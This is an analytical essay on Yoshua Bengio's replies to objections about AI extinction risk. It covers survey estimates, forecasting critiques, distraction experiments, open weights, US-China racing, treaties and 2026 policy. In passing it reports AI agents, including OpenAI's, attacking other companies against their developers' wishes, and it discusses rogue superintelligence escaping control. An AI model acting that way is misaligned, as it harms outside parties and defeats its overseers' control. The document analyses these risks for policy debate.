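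The same evidence is a problem for Bengio's argument, though. He values experts' estimates because he thinks experts have learned a great deal about how the world works and can use that knowledge intuitively. If researchers who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, their 5% may not reflect much expertise.

The median answer to the question about extremely bad effects also stayed at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys and respondents moved their forecast date for human-level machines 13 years earlier. They may think that timing has little to do with the risk, or they may use "5%" to mean that something is unlikely but possible.

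Grace claims less for the survey than Bengio does. People had often assumed that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, which, if true, would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. The survey showed that this assumption was false, and it can show that even if none of its numbers is accurate.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results when it posted its FAQ in October 2025. Other groups have asked experts related questions since then.

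The most useful figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses fast enough to match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

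Like Bengio's poll, these questions separate the speed of progress from the danger that follows, and the rapid scenario is fairly close to his statement A. The estimated risk is five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, which suggests that much of the disagreement about risk is about timing. Even in the slow scenario the estimate is 2%, which is far too high for a comparison with Pascal.

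Other surveys used a lower bar for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a loss of $100 billion was enough to count, and a single severe hurricane can cause that much damage. The survey's 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if nothing changes. This result is a good reason to take AI's risks seriously as a group, but it is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction.

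Who answers matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event on the subject at Harvard, using a slightly altered version of the first AI Impacts question. Before the event began, their median answer was about 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample, and a poll that drew on them would supply a very high number for Bengio's averaging method.

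Some surveys measure agreement with statements rather than probability estimates. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field received answers from 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he had contacted. He found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, and researchers who are concerned about catastrophic risks don't all share Bengio's estimate.

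Researchers may also have become more willing to slow down. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only about 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. The questions are too different for an exact comparison.

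### "Feelings dressed up as numbers"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore nearly all of these figures. They published their case in AI as Normal Technology in July 2024, the same month as Bengio's second reply. They don't mention Bengio, but they criticize the AI Impacts survey he had cited.

They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. One is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, which are common enough for the method to work. They say it doesn't work for human extinction by AI because no past event is similar enough. Neither the extinction of animals nor the industrial revolution can be used to estimate how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

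A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts because they have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to estimate how often larger ones occur and what effects they would have. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics, so forecasters of AI risk have to rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

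Subjective estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to explain why we can't use forecasters' records to decide whose estimates of very small risks to trust. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. To be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster would score better, we would have to check about a hundred million predictions under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone who greatly exaggerates very small risks can therefore have an almost perfect record.

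This is a more serious problem for the 5% figure than the response rate is, because even a survey with full participation would only measure what researchers feel.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities. It argues that they make people accountable, because we can track who predicts AI progress correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI progress can be useful. But they deny that being good at predicting test scores shows any skill at predicting extinction, and the argument about accountability doesn't address this objection.

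They are less convincing when they argue that the estimates are probably too high. They suggest that people who go into AI tend to believe it will change the world, and that among safety researchers a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. Both suggestions are plausible. But in a footnote they set aside the reasons why people might *underestimate* the risk, on the grounds that anyone who wants to restrict freedom has to justify the numbers. This reverses Bengio's burden-of-proof rule and excludes the motivated reasoning he later admitted to.

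A reader objected below the essay that the same uncertainty applies to its own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, but they have no past cases or theory from which to calculate that either.

The argument came up again in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), Shendruk objected that the number made a wild claim sound scientific. Shendruk also accidentally showed how easily such figures change as people repeat them, quoting the researcher's phrase "within the next decade" and then giving the deadline as 2030.

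### Bengio's concession

Bengio concedes part of this objection. In the 2024 essay, he admits that nobody can model the future of AI as scientists model the climate. He would trust the 5% figure only "to some extent", much as we trust economists' long-term predictions, and he says that polls alone are not enough to drive policy.

He still thinks that the polls give governments an important signal, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that policymakers should ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the number itself. Intuition is most reliable when people can learn from their mistakes, as chess players do, and nobody has had any practice at predicting extinction.

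Most of Bengio's case doesn't depend on the survey's 5% figure. He asks what would happen if people built a superintelligent AI and it had dangerous goals, and his arguments that both are possible don't rely on the survey. He needs the figure mainly to show that he isn't repeating Pascal's wager, and a believable account of how the disaster could happen shows that nearly as well.

### What the estimates can't decide

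The exact probability hardly matters for inexpensive measures. Suppose the risk of extinction is only 0.01%, the top of LeCun's range, and a program of research and testing reduces it by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, the program would still save 80,000 lives on average. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, so they could support many of the same programs without accepting any of Bengio's numbers.

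Measures with large downsides are harder to justify without knowing how large the risk is. Bengio accepts that slowing down could mean finding a cure for cancer a bit later, and cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose a slowdown delays the cure by one year and reduces the risk of extinction by a tenth. If that risk is 5%, the slowdown saves 40 million lives on average, far more than the 10 million lost to the delay. If the risk is 0.38%, the median forecasting expert's estimate, it saves only about 3 million. The lives saved and lost are equal at a risk of 1.25%, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the real risk is higher or lower.

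The calculation leaves out future generations. If we counted everyone who might ever be born, almost any slowdown would be worthwhile, but we would then be deciding on the size of the stakes alone, as in Pascal's wager.

The reduction of a tenth is also a guess. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that judging a policy requires an estimate of what it would change, and that for AI it is hard to estimate even what would happen without the policy. Companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask. Bengio's formula avoids this difficulty by assuming that nothing relevant changes, so we can't use it to estimate how much any particular law or treaty would help.

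In both replies, Bengio calls for more research to reduce this uncertainty. His argument is a good case for that research, but a government couldn't use it to decide whether to accept a delay of one year or ten.

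## Replies to the claim that warnings and restrictions do more harm than good

Someone can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still object to Bengio's warnings and the restrictions he wants. The warnings could draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. The restrictions could leave AI in the hands of a few companies, keep good AI systems from people who would use them for defense, or delay medical advances while a rival country keeps developing AI. Proving that superintelligence is possible would do little to answer these objections, because they concern what happens when people act on the warnings.

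### Warnings and present harms

The skeptic in the FAQ says that emphasizing existential risk takes attention from AI's current harms and from the marginalized people who speak about them. Bengio calls this "a very important point", and he had worked on such harms himself, including through the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI. But he denies that anyone has to choose between addressing current harms and existential risk. Climate change is already causing droughts, he says, and nobody takes that as a reason to ignore future sea-level rise.

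By 2024, people had asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it would "suck all the air out of the room". He answered that it would be unusual to tell climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of the campaign against child labor. He also argued that the two camps should be allies because both want governments to protect the public through regulation and public oversight. He thinks their quarrel makes this less likely.

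The climate comparison is only partly right. Droughts and rising seas have the same cause, so cutting emissions reduces both, but AI's harms have less in common. Bengio replies that the remedies overlap, since audits, tests and oversight can reveal discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. An inspector with the power to demand a company's records could indeed find both. But software that unfairly rejects job applicants may be small and cheap, and a law against catastrophe may cover only the largest models, so the two camps can both want regulation and still want different laws. According to Swoboda and colleagues, when Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, one reason he gave was that it overlooked smaller, specialized models that could prove just as disruptive.

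Some critics who focus on present harms don't want the alliance. Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, the linguist whose paper on meaning Bowman had discussed, wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American. The article lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. It accuses corporate laboratories of using poor research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Its example is the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call toothless.

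Hanna and Bender's objection is stronger than the one Bengio answers. He shows that a democracy can discuss two things at once. They worry that when the discussion reaches a government, officials may treat a vague promise about extinction as an achievement and do nothing about landlords' screening software. Their essay is weaker when it dismisses catastrophe as a fantasy, partly on the grounds that language models can't reason. That claim has become very hard to maintain now that AI systems do hours of skilled work in software and mathematics.

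Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and leading critic of the AI industry, told Goodman in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026) that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. She said company leaders present faulty, unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves, which helps them avoid liability under existing laws.

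Bengio had addressed this suspicion a week earlier in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026). He said he understood why people suspected "a marketing stunt", but that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behavior of AI agents. He also asked for compulsory liability insurance and for scientists independent of the companies. Gebru rejects his view of the danger, but they seem to want much the same thing on liability.

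There are signs of the alliance he hoped for. In September 2026 the left-wing magazine *The Nation* published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which urged readers to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". Futrelle was reacting to that summer's reports of AI agents attacking other companies, so the incidents probably persuaded him more than any comparison with sea levels.

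### An experiment with headlines

The distraction objection includes the testable psychological claim that people who hear about extinction worry less about everything else. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses before seeing the results.

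They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. In each study, one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

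Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

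| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
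| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The headlines didn't clearly reduce concern about immediate harms on any measure, and in the first study they slightly increased it. In the third study, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

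The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If Hoes and Gilardi had stopped in May 2024, critics could have cited it as tentative support for the distraction objection. But the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, found a small rise. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The earlier result was therefore probably due to chance, though the article's title slightly overstates the evidence.

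The experiment also differs from what the critics fear, because participants read five headlines once, whereas newspapers have printed such headlines for years. People can rate two dangers equally high, but foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a response to the study, went further and called the distraction claim untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives a better reading. It counts the result against a simple version of the objection, about individuals, but leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention.

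### Money and laws

Swoboda and colleagues looked at four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, corporate messages about the distant future, and laws aimed at future AI. They found little support for any of them. For example, investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains this at least as well as any warning does. Governor Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that AI ethics organizations continued to receive funding and that public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady.

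One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so a skeptic may want to check the paper's claims against another source. The evidence also can't show what would have happened without the warnings. Even if funding for work on discrimination held steady, it could have grown if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing racist material from training data makes sense to someone worried about bias but could seem useless to someone worried about ASI.

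Besides denying a trade-off, Bengio wrote in the FAQ that attention to existential risk was helping the cause of regulating current harms "more than any other previous attempt". He cited declarations by Joe Biden and by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. Declarations are weak evidence, though, and Hanna and Bender would say they are exactly the kind of result they object to.

Warnings of extinction may also do little to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, anyone who wants strict regulation of ASI has a practical reason to talk about present harms more often. Their study came before the incidents of summer 2026, which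 may have made rogue AI seem more concrete.

### "Under lock and key"

LeCun's objection is about who will control AI. In late October 2023, according to Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), he accused the heads of leading AI companies of "fear-mongering". He thought governments would believe them and impose rules that hurt their competitors, leaving "a small number of companies" in control of AI, an outcome he called a catastrophe. When Hinton joined the argument, LeCun told him that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put AI "under lock and key" by banning open research and open models.

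LeCun argued, without accusing Bengio of dishonesty, that a sincere warning can serve somebody else's interests. He had an interest too, since his employer, Meta, published the weights of its models. But open weights let a university or a small company study a model, change it and keep using it without anyone's permission, and strict rules could take that away.

When Business Insider asked Bengio about the dispute that week, he agreed that governments shouldn't listen only to technology companies, and called the concentration of power "the number two problem" after existential risk. That ranking doesn't settle what to do when a measure against existential risk also concentrates power.

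Bengio gave a fuller answer in 2024. He wrote that open science had brought great progress, and that publishing the weights of models then available was plausibly doing more good than harm, because academics needed them for safety research and the models didn't seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. But he worried about later systems. Somebody would have to decide when a model had become too dangerous to publish, and he thought anyone who believes in democracy would leave that decision to elected governments rather than company executives.

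He then compared the weights of an AGI to the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and wrote that anyone who wouldn't publish the sequence should think twice about publishing the weights. His field had grown by sharing its results, and he described the question of whether shared knowledge is always good as "painful for me".

Bengio's technical reasons for caution about releasing model weights are solid. People can misuse closed models too, but having a model's weights makes it easier to find ways to attack it. A company can fix flaws in a closed model, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Further training can also bring out dangerous abilities that the original developer never saw. Bengio mentioned a Swiss study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary people when it had information about the person it was talking to, and he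 asked what a model might do after training on millions of attempts to change people's minds.

The virus comparison shows that some information is too dangerous to publish, but it makes the decision look easier than it is. Few people have any use for the genome of a deadly virus, while millions could use a very capable AI, so withholding the AI would deprive far more people of something useful. Even dangerous genomes are sometimes published, as in 2005, when scientists released the full genome of the 1918 flu after deciding that the benefits to research outweighed the danger.

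Bengio also doubts that open weights would spread power very far. Training the most advanced systems keeps getting more expensive, so only a few organizations will be able to do it, and they will have immense power even if they publish the results. This is a good point against LeCun, because people who rely on a company's free models depend on that company to release the next one.

### Who would hold the key

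Bengio proposes "multistakeholder governance" instead of open weights. Governments would force the companies that build the most powerful systems to give board seats to people from civil society, independent science and the international community. Companies would have to disclose what their systems can do, though not necessarily how they built them. Trustworthy researchers could examine the code under technical controls that stop them from taking a copy.

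Bengio had gone further in the FAQ, where he wanted neutral international organizations to develop the most powerful systems. He suggested combining the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, with CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. Everyone would share the profits, but not everyone could own the technology. The only systems he would restrict access to were superhuman ones that nobody had shown to be safe.

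These ideas are sensible but mostly untried, and the closest precedent isn't encouraging. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had no duty to make money for investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 but took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A few outside members on a company's board might find it just as hard to overrule its executives.

Whereas LeCun feared companies, the skeptic in Bengio's FAQ fears that a government could use the risk of extinction as an excuse to monitor every keyboard and make everyone wear a camera around their neck. Bengio agrees that this would be terrible. He adds that it would be dangerous, because authoritarian rulers have nobody to correct their mistakes and may convince themselves that an AI disaster would spare them. He points out that democracies already regulate weapons, monitor large movements of money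 and restrict human cloning without becoming police states.

However, in the same answer Bengio recommends that people register in person for any internet account that lets them act online. His aim of stopping AI systems from posing as human beings is reasonable. But a government could use such a register to identify who is behind every account, and he doesn't discuss how useful that would be to an authoritarian successor.

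### Many good AIs against a few bad ones

Supporters of open weights also argue that a world full of AI systems could defend itself, because most people are decent and their AIs would outnumber the bad ones.

Bengio agreed with part of this in 2023. He wrote that a large and varied set of safe AIs, about as intelligent as a rogue one, should help counter it. They could detect new pathogens, watch for fraud and protect computer networks. But someone has to make those AIs safe first, and if one laboratory suddenly got far ahead of the others, there would be no AIs of similar ability to defend against its system.

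In 2024 Bengio added that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee a well-behaved AI. The point was still theoretical then, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although the company didn't want them to. We therefore can't infer much about how many AIs are good from how many owners are.

Bengio's main reply is that having more defenders helps much less when an attacker can prepare in secret and strike once, and he gives the example of a biological weapon. More defenders do help when each one makes the attack harder, as when many programmers look for flaws in the same software.

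People have rarely used biological weapons in war, and Bengio thinks the main reason is that a pathogen can infect whoever releases it. Even an army with a cure can't be sure it will still work after the pathogen mutates. An AI trying to eliminate humanity wouldn't face this risk, because it can't catch a disease. Armies' past restraint is therefore a poor guide to what such an AI would do.

The most serious counterargument is that Bengio's 2023 case, like his formula for the risk, compares a future attacker with current defenses. By the time anyone can build a superhuman rogue AI, people will presumably have many other systems nearly as capable to help them design vaccines, find weaknesses in software and watch for suspicious behavior. To show that a rogue AI would be catastrophic, Bengio has to show that it could defeat humanity even with this help.

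He could give several reasons why good AIs might fail to protect people from bad ones. If nobody learns to align very capable systems, people won't have defenders they can trust. A cautious majority might also agree not to build such systems, while a reckless group builds one anyway. Or attacking may require less ability than defending. Suppose AI could design a deadly pathogen in 2030, but it took until 2033 for AI to be able to help people develop, make and distribute a cure within weeks. For those three years, the good AIs would fail however many there were.

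These possibilities are all plausible, but each needs its own evidence, and the answer probably differs by type of attack. AI may well give defenders the advantage in software, where they can search their own code before an attacker sees it. Defenders look worse off in biology, because people have to test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine in the physical world. Bengio's reply refutes the claim that good AIs would win just because there are more of them, but it doesn't show that they would lose.

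In the FAQ, he also concluded from the objection that an international organization should design a safe superhuman AI to help protect us, since somebody may build a rogue AI despite every law and treaty. He therefore relies on good AI too, but on a carefully supervised one, whereas LeCun would rely on many.

### Delay, China and treaties

Bengio replies that people who want faster progress have considered only its benefits. He argues that medical advances that doubled our life expectancy would not be worth a serious chance that everyone would die or lose their freedom. This is clearly right for a large risk, but some small risks may be worth taking to avoid delaying a cure for cancer.

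Bengio is less confident about rivalry with China. He believes democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies do, and he worries that AI could help autocrats stay in power or even lead to an autocratic world government. He calls the situation "a tragic dilemma". But he thinks both countries face the same danger from a rogue ASI, which wouldn't stop at any border. He hopes they will invest in safety as well as capability, and perhaps collaborate on safety research that doesn't make AI more powerful.

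A shared danger doesn't always make it sensible to slow down, though. Suppose a country gains 10 points by winning the race, loses 10 by losing it, and loses another 100 if anyone's ASI escapes control. If both countries race or both hold back, they tie, and neither gains or loses points from the race itself. Suppose the chance of an escape is zero if neither country races, 20% if one does and 25% if both do. If China holds back, the United States should hold back too, because racing would gain it 10 points but add an average loss of 20 from the risk of an escape. But if China races, the United States loses an average of 30 points by holding back and only 25 by racing.

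With these numbers, each country will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. If the chances of an escape are 5% and 6%, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Bengio's reply therefore works only if both governments think the risk is high and can check on each other. Bengio himself feared that leaders would give more weight to a rival's supremacy, which centuries of war have made familiar, than to a loss of control that still seemed speculative.

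Bengio names two conditions for a successful AI treaty: a common interest in it, and a way to verify that everyone complies. Verification is difficult because software is easy to change and hide. Advanced chips are easier to control, since very few companies can make them, and engineers could design chips that run only code approved by an authority that all sides had chosen. Bengio admits that these controls would fail if somebody found a way to train AI with far less computing power. They would also fail if somebody stole the finished weights, because using a trained model doesn't require the best chips. Weights that a company publishes create the same problem, so a treaty based on chips would probably have to restrict open weights as well.

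A treaty also needs more than two countries to sign it. Bengio thinks poorer countries would join only if it shared AI's benefits and prevented richer countries from using AI to dominate them. The only treaty proposal he discusses is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed, and in his October 2026 letter Bengio wrote that a race "neither side would step out of first" had undone it within a year.

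The last objection is that it is too late to do any of this. In 2023 Bengio compared himself to climate activists, who keep going because they can still reduce future harm even though some has already happened. In 2024 he conceded that researchers may already have found most of the principles needed for AGI. But he argued that people can still influence how companies use those principles, and that merely reducing the probability of catastrophe "would be a win". To keep up with a fast-moving technology, he suggested flexible laws like those that govern American aviation, and nonprofit organizations that compete to design better safety tests. This is a good answer to fatalism, though it doesn't show that any particular rule will arrive soon enough to help.

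### The position in late 2026

Bengio wrote in 2024 that governments already agreed on a path of safety research, regulation and treaties, and cited the summits in Britain and Seoul. By 2026 they had moved away from that path. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the first summit's declaration had focused heavily on safety. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

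In September, the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) opened with AI's promise for productivity and industrial growth. All 20 members, including China and Russia, have also endorsed a nonbinding American framework that favors light regulation and advises against new regulatory agencies. Agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI is mildly encouraging for treaties in general, but this framework is close to the opposite of what Bengio wants.

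American policy has mostly followed the argument about the race. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in the spring that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation and that winning required fewer "bureaucratic hurdles". On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Goodman lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI among those present. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, which people can check.

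AI companies have begun to ask for more restrictions. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because both are slow. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. At the end of that month, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

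Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Gebru had used the same words two months earlier, although she wants much stricter laws for the companies and Sacks wants looser ones. A 60-day wait doesn't obviously favor large companies over small ones, but large companies can more easily afford outside testing and risk assessments.

These proposals also complicate Bengio's 2024 claim that people who oppose regulation often have a financial interest in faster progress, because some of the people with the most to gain from AI now say they want rules. LeCun could reply that he predicted this in 2023. Bengio believes the companies' warnings about the danger but rejects their claim to be helpless. He told the Security Council that "the race is not a law of nature" but a result of the companies' choices. He said they could slow down if they wanted to, but that nobody should count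 on it.

In his October letter, Bengio rejected the argument that the United States must race to reach self-improving AI before China does. He also rejected the argument that each American company must get there first because only it would use the technology morally. His reason in both cases was that neither country and none of the companies was prepared to build such AI safely.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks winning would make us safe. It is weaker against someone who expects the other side to race regardless, because that person can agree that everybody is unprepared and still prefer not to lose. To answer that objection, Bengio would have to show that one country or company reduces the danger substantially by stopping alone, which he doesn't attempt in the letter.

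He also wrote that he did not believe governments were on track to regulate in time, "even while the companies ask for it". After three years of telling fatalists that institutions could still act, he was now appealing to individual employees to resign. He nonetheless wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control, and that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. But he said LawZero and similar organizations lacked the time that the laws and treaties were supposed to provide.

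### Where Bengio's fears conflict

Bengio's hopes for treaties have fared worst in practice, but his replies to LeCun's objection about concentrated power leave the most unresolved. It is fairly clear what would make a treaty work, even if the two governments never do it. Researchers can learn more about whether extinction warnings affect budgets and which kinds of attack favor the attacker. It is much less clear what evidence would show how much power to concentrate in order to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

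His rule about the burden of proof doesn't help here, because it supports equal caution about publishing the weights and restricting them. Restricting open weights makes it harder for a terrorist to get a dangerous system, but easier for a few companies or a government to dominate everyone else. Other experts also find the two dangers hard to rank. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 26.8% of the experts surveyed listed weapons and cyberattacks among their three greatest concerns for the next five years, and 23.5% listed the centralization of power.

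Bengio proposes restricting access and sharing control at the same time. In 2026 the American government started to review the most advanced systems before it had arranged to share control. Its framework for these reviews is voluntary and confidential, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Bengio would presumably sign such a letter, because a private arrangement between a government and a few companies leaves out the independent scientists, civil society groups and foreign representatives who are supposed to make his restrictions safe for democracy.

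The licensing and compulsory insurance he now recommends could have a similar effect, since a large company can pay for them and a university may not be able to. In his 2024 essay, he doesn't say whether he would still restrict open weights if governments accepted the restrictions but refused to share control.

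## Whether the skeptics answered

Bengio wrote in the FAQ that he would have liked someone to convince him he was wrong. Several prominent skeptics have since made their case, but mostly against other opponents. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, appeared in July 2023, a month after the FAQ, and rejected the general position that AI poses an existential risk without naming Bengio. Narayanan and Kapoor set out a rival view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and explained that answering every counterargument would have made the essay several times longer. The psychologist Steven Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) takes nearly an hour to read, but it is a reply to a blogger. None of these writers went through Bengio's FAQ or his 2024 essay objection by objection, though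 someone else may have done so.

Other responses were shorter. Andrew Ng's letter *Existential Risk?* called for a conversation about "realistic risks", but it came out before the FAQ. It was responding to a one-sentence statement on extinction that leading researchers had signed the week before. Lemire's 2026 post names Bengio but is closer to a dismissal than a reply.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She explained that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the rule against killing people. Bengio had answered this objection ten months earlier by arguing that a system may know what people want and still not do it. Mitchell doesn't explain in the interview why she thinks his answer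 fails, though an interview leaves little room for rebuttal.

### The Munk Debate

Mitchell and LeCun did debate Bengio in person in June 2023, the month the FAQ appeared. At a Munk Debate, one of a series of public debates in Toronto, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" against them. *Munk AI debate*, a post by a writer who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, lists five ways the two sides talked past each other.

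One misunderstanding was about what counts as a threat. LeCun suggested that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that they would solve the problem. In the post's analogy, an outsider can truthfully say that fires rarely spread through whole cities, but the fire chief has to worry about it constantly because the fire department prevents it. LeCun and Bengio could therefore have agreed about the facts and still voted differently on the motion.

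The speakers also repeatedly discussed timelines and language models, although the motion mentioned neither. Bengio and Tegmark thought that superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, partly because of what language models could do. LeCun, who opposed them in the debate, thought human-level AI might arrive in the same period, but through research like his own. His partner, Mitchell, expected both approaches to fail and did not expect dangerous AI in the foreseeable future.

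The post criticizes Bengio here too, for nearly conceding that the risk matters only if AI is less than 20 years away. It argues that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, everybody would call it an existential threat. This is a fair point about the motion but a weaker one about policy, since a government with a century to prepare can reasonably do other things first.

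All four speakers drifted into arguing about which policies would be good. Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that even discussing existential risk was a dangerous distraction. The post objects that this assumes the answer to the question being debated. If the chance of extinction is above 10%, it deserves attention even if other problems then get less. A negligible chance would be reason enough to ignore the risk, whether or not discussing it is a distraction.

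LeCun and the post's writer still disagreed on two deeper points. LeCun believed he knew, at least in outline, how to build a human-level AI that would stay obedient. The writer thinks LeCun's design would produce systems that pursued their own interests. If that is right, LeCun is also wrong to hope that good people's AIs will stop bad people's AIs.

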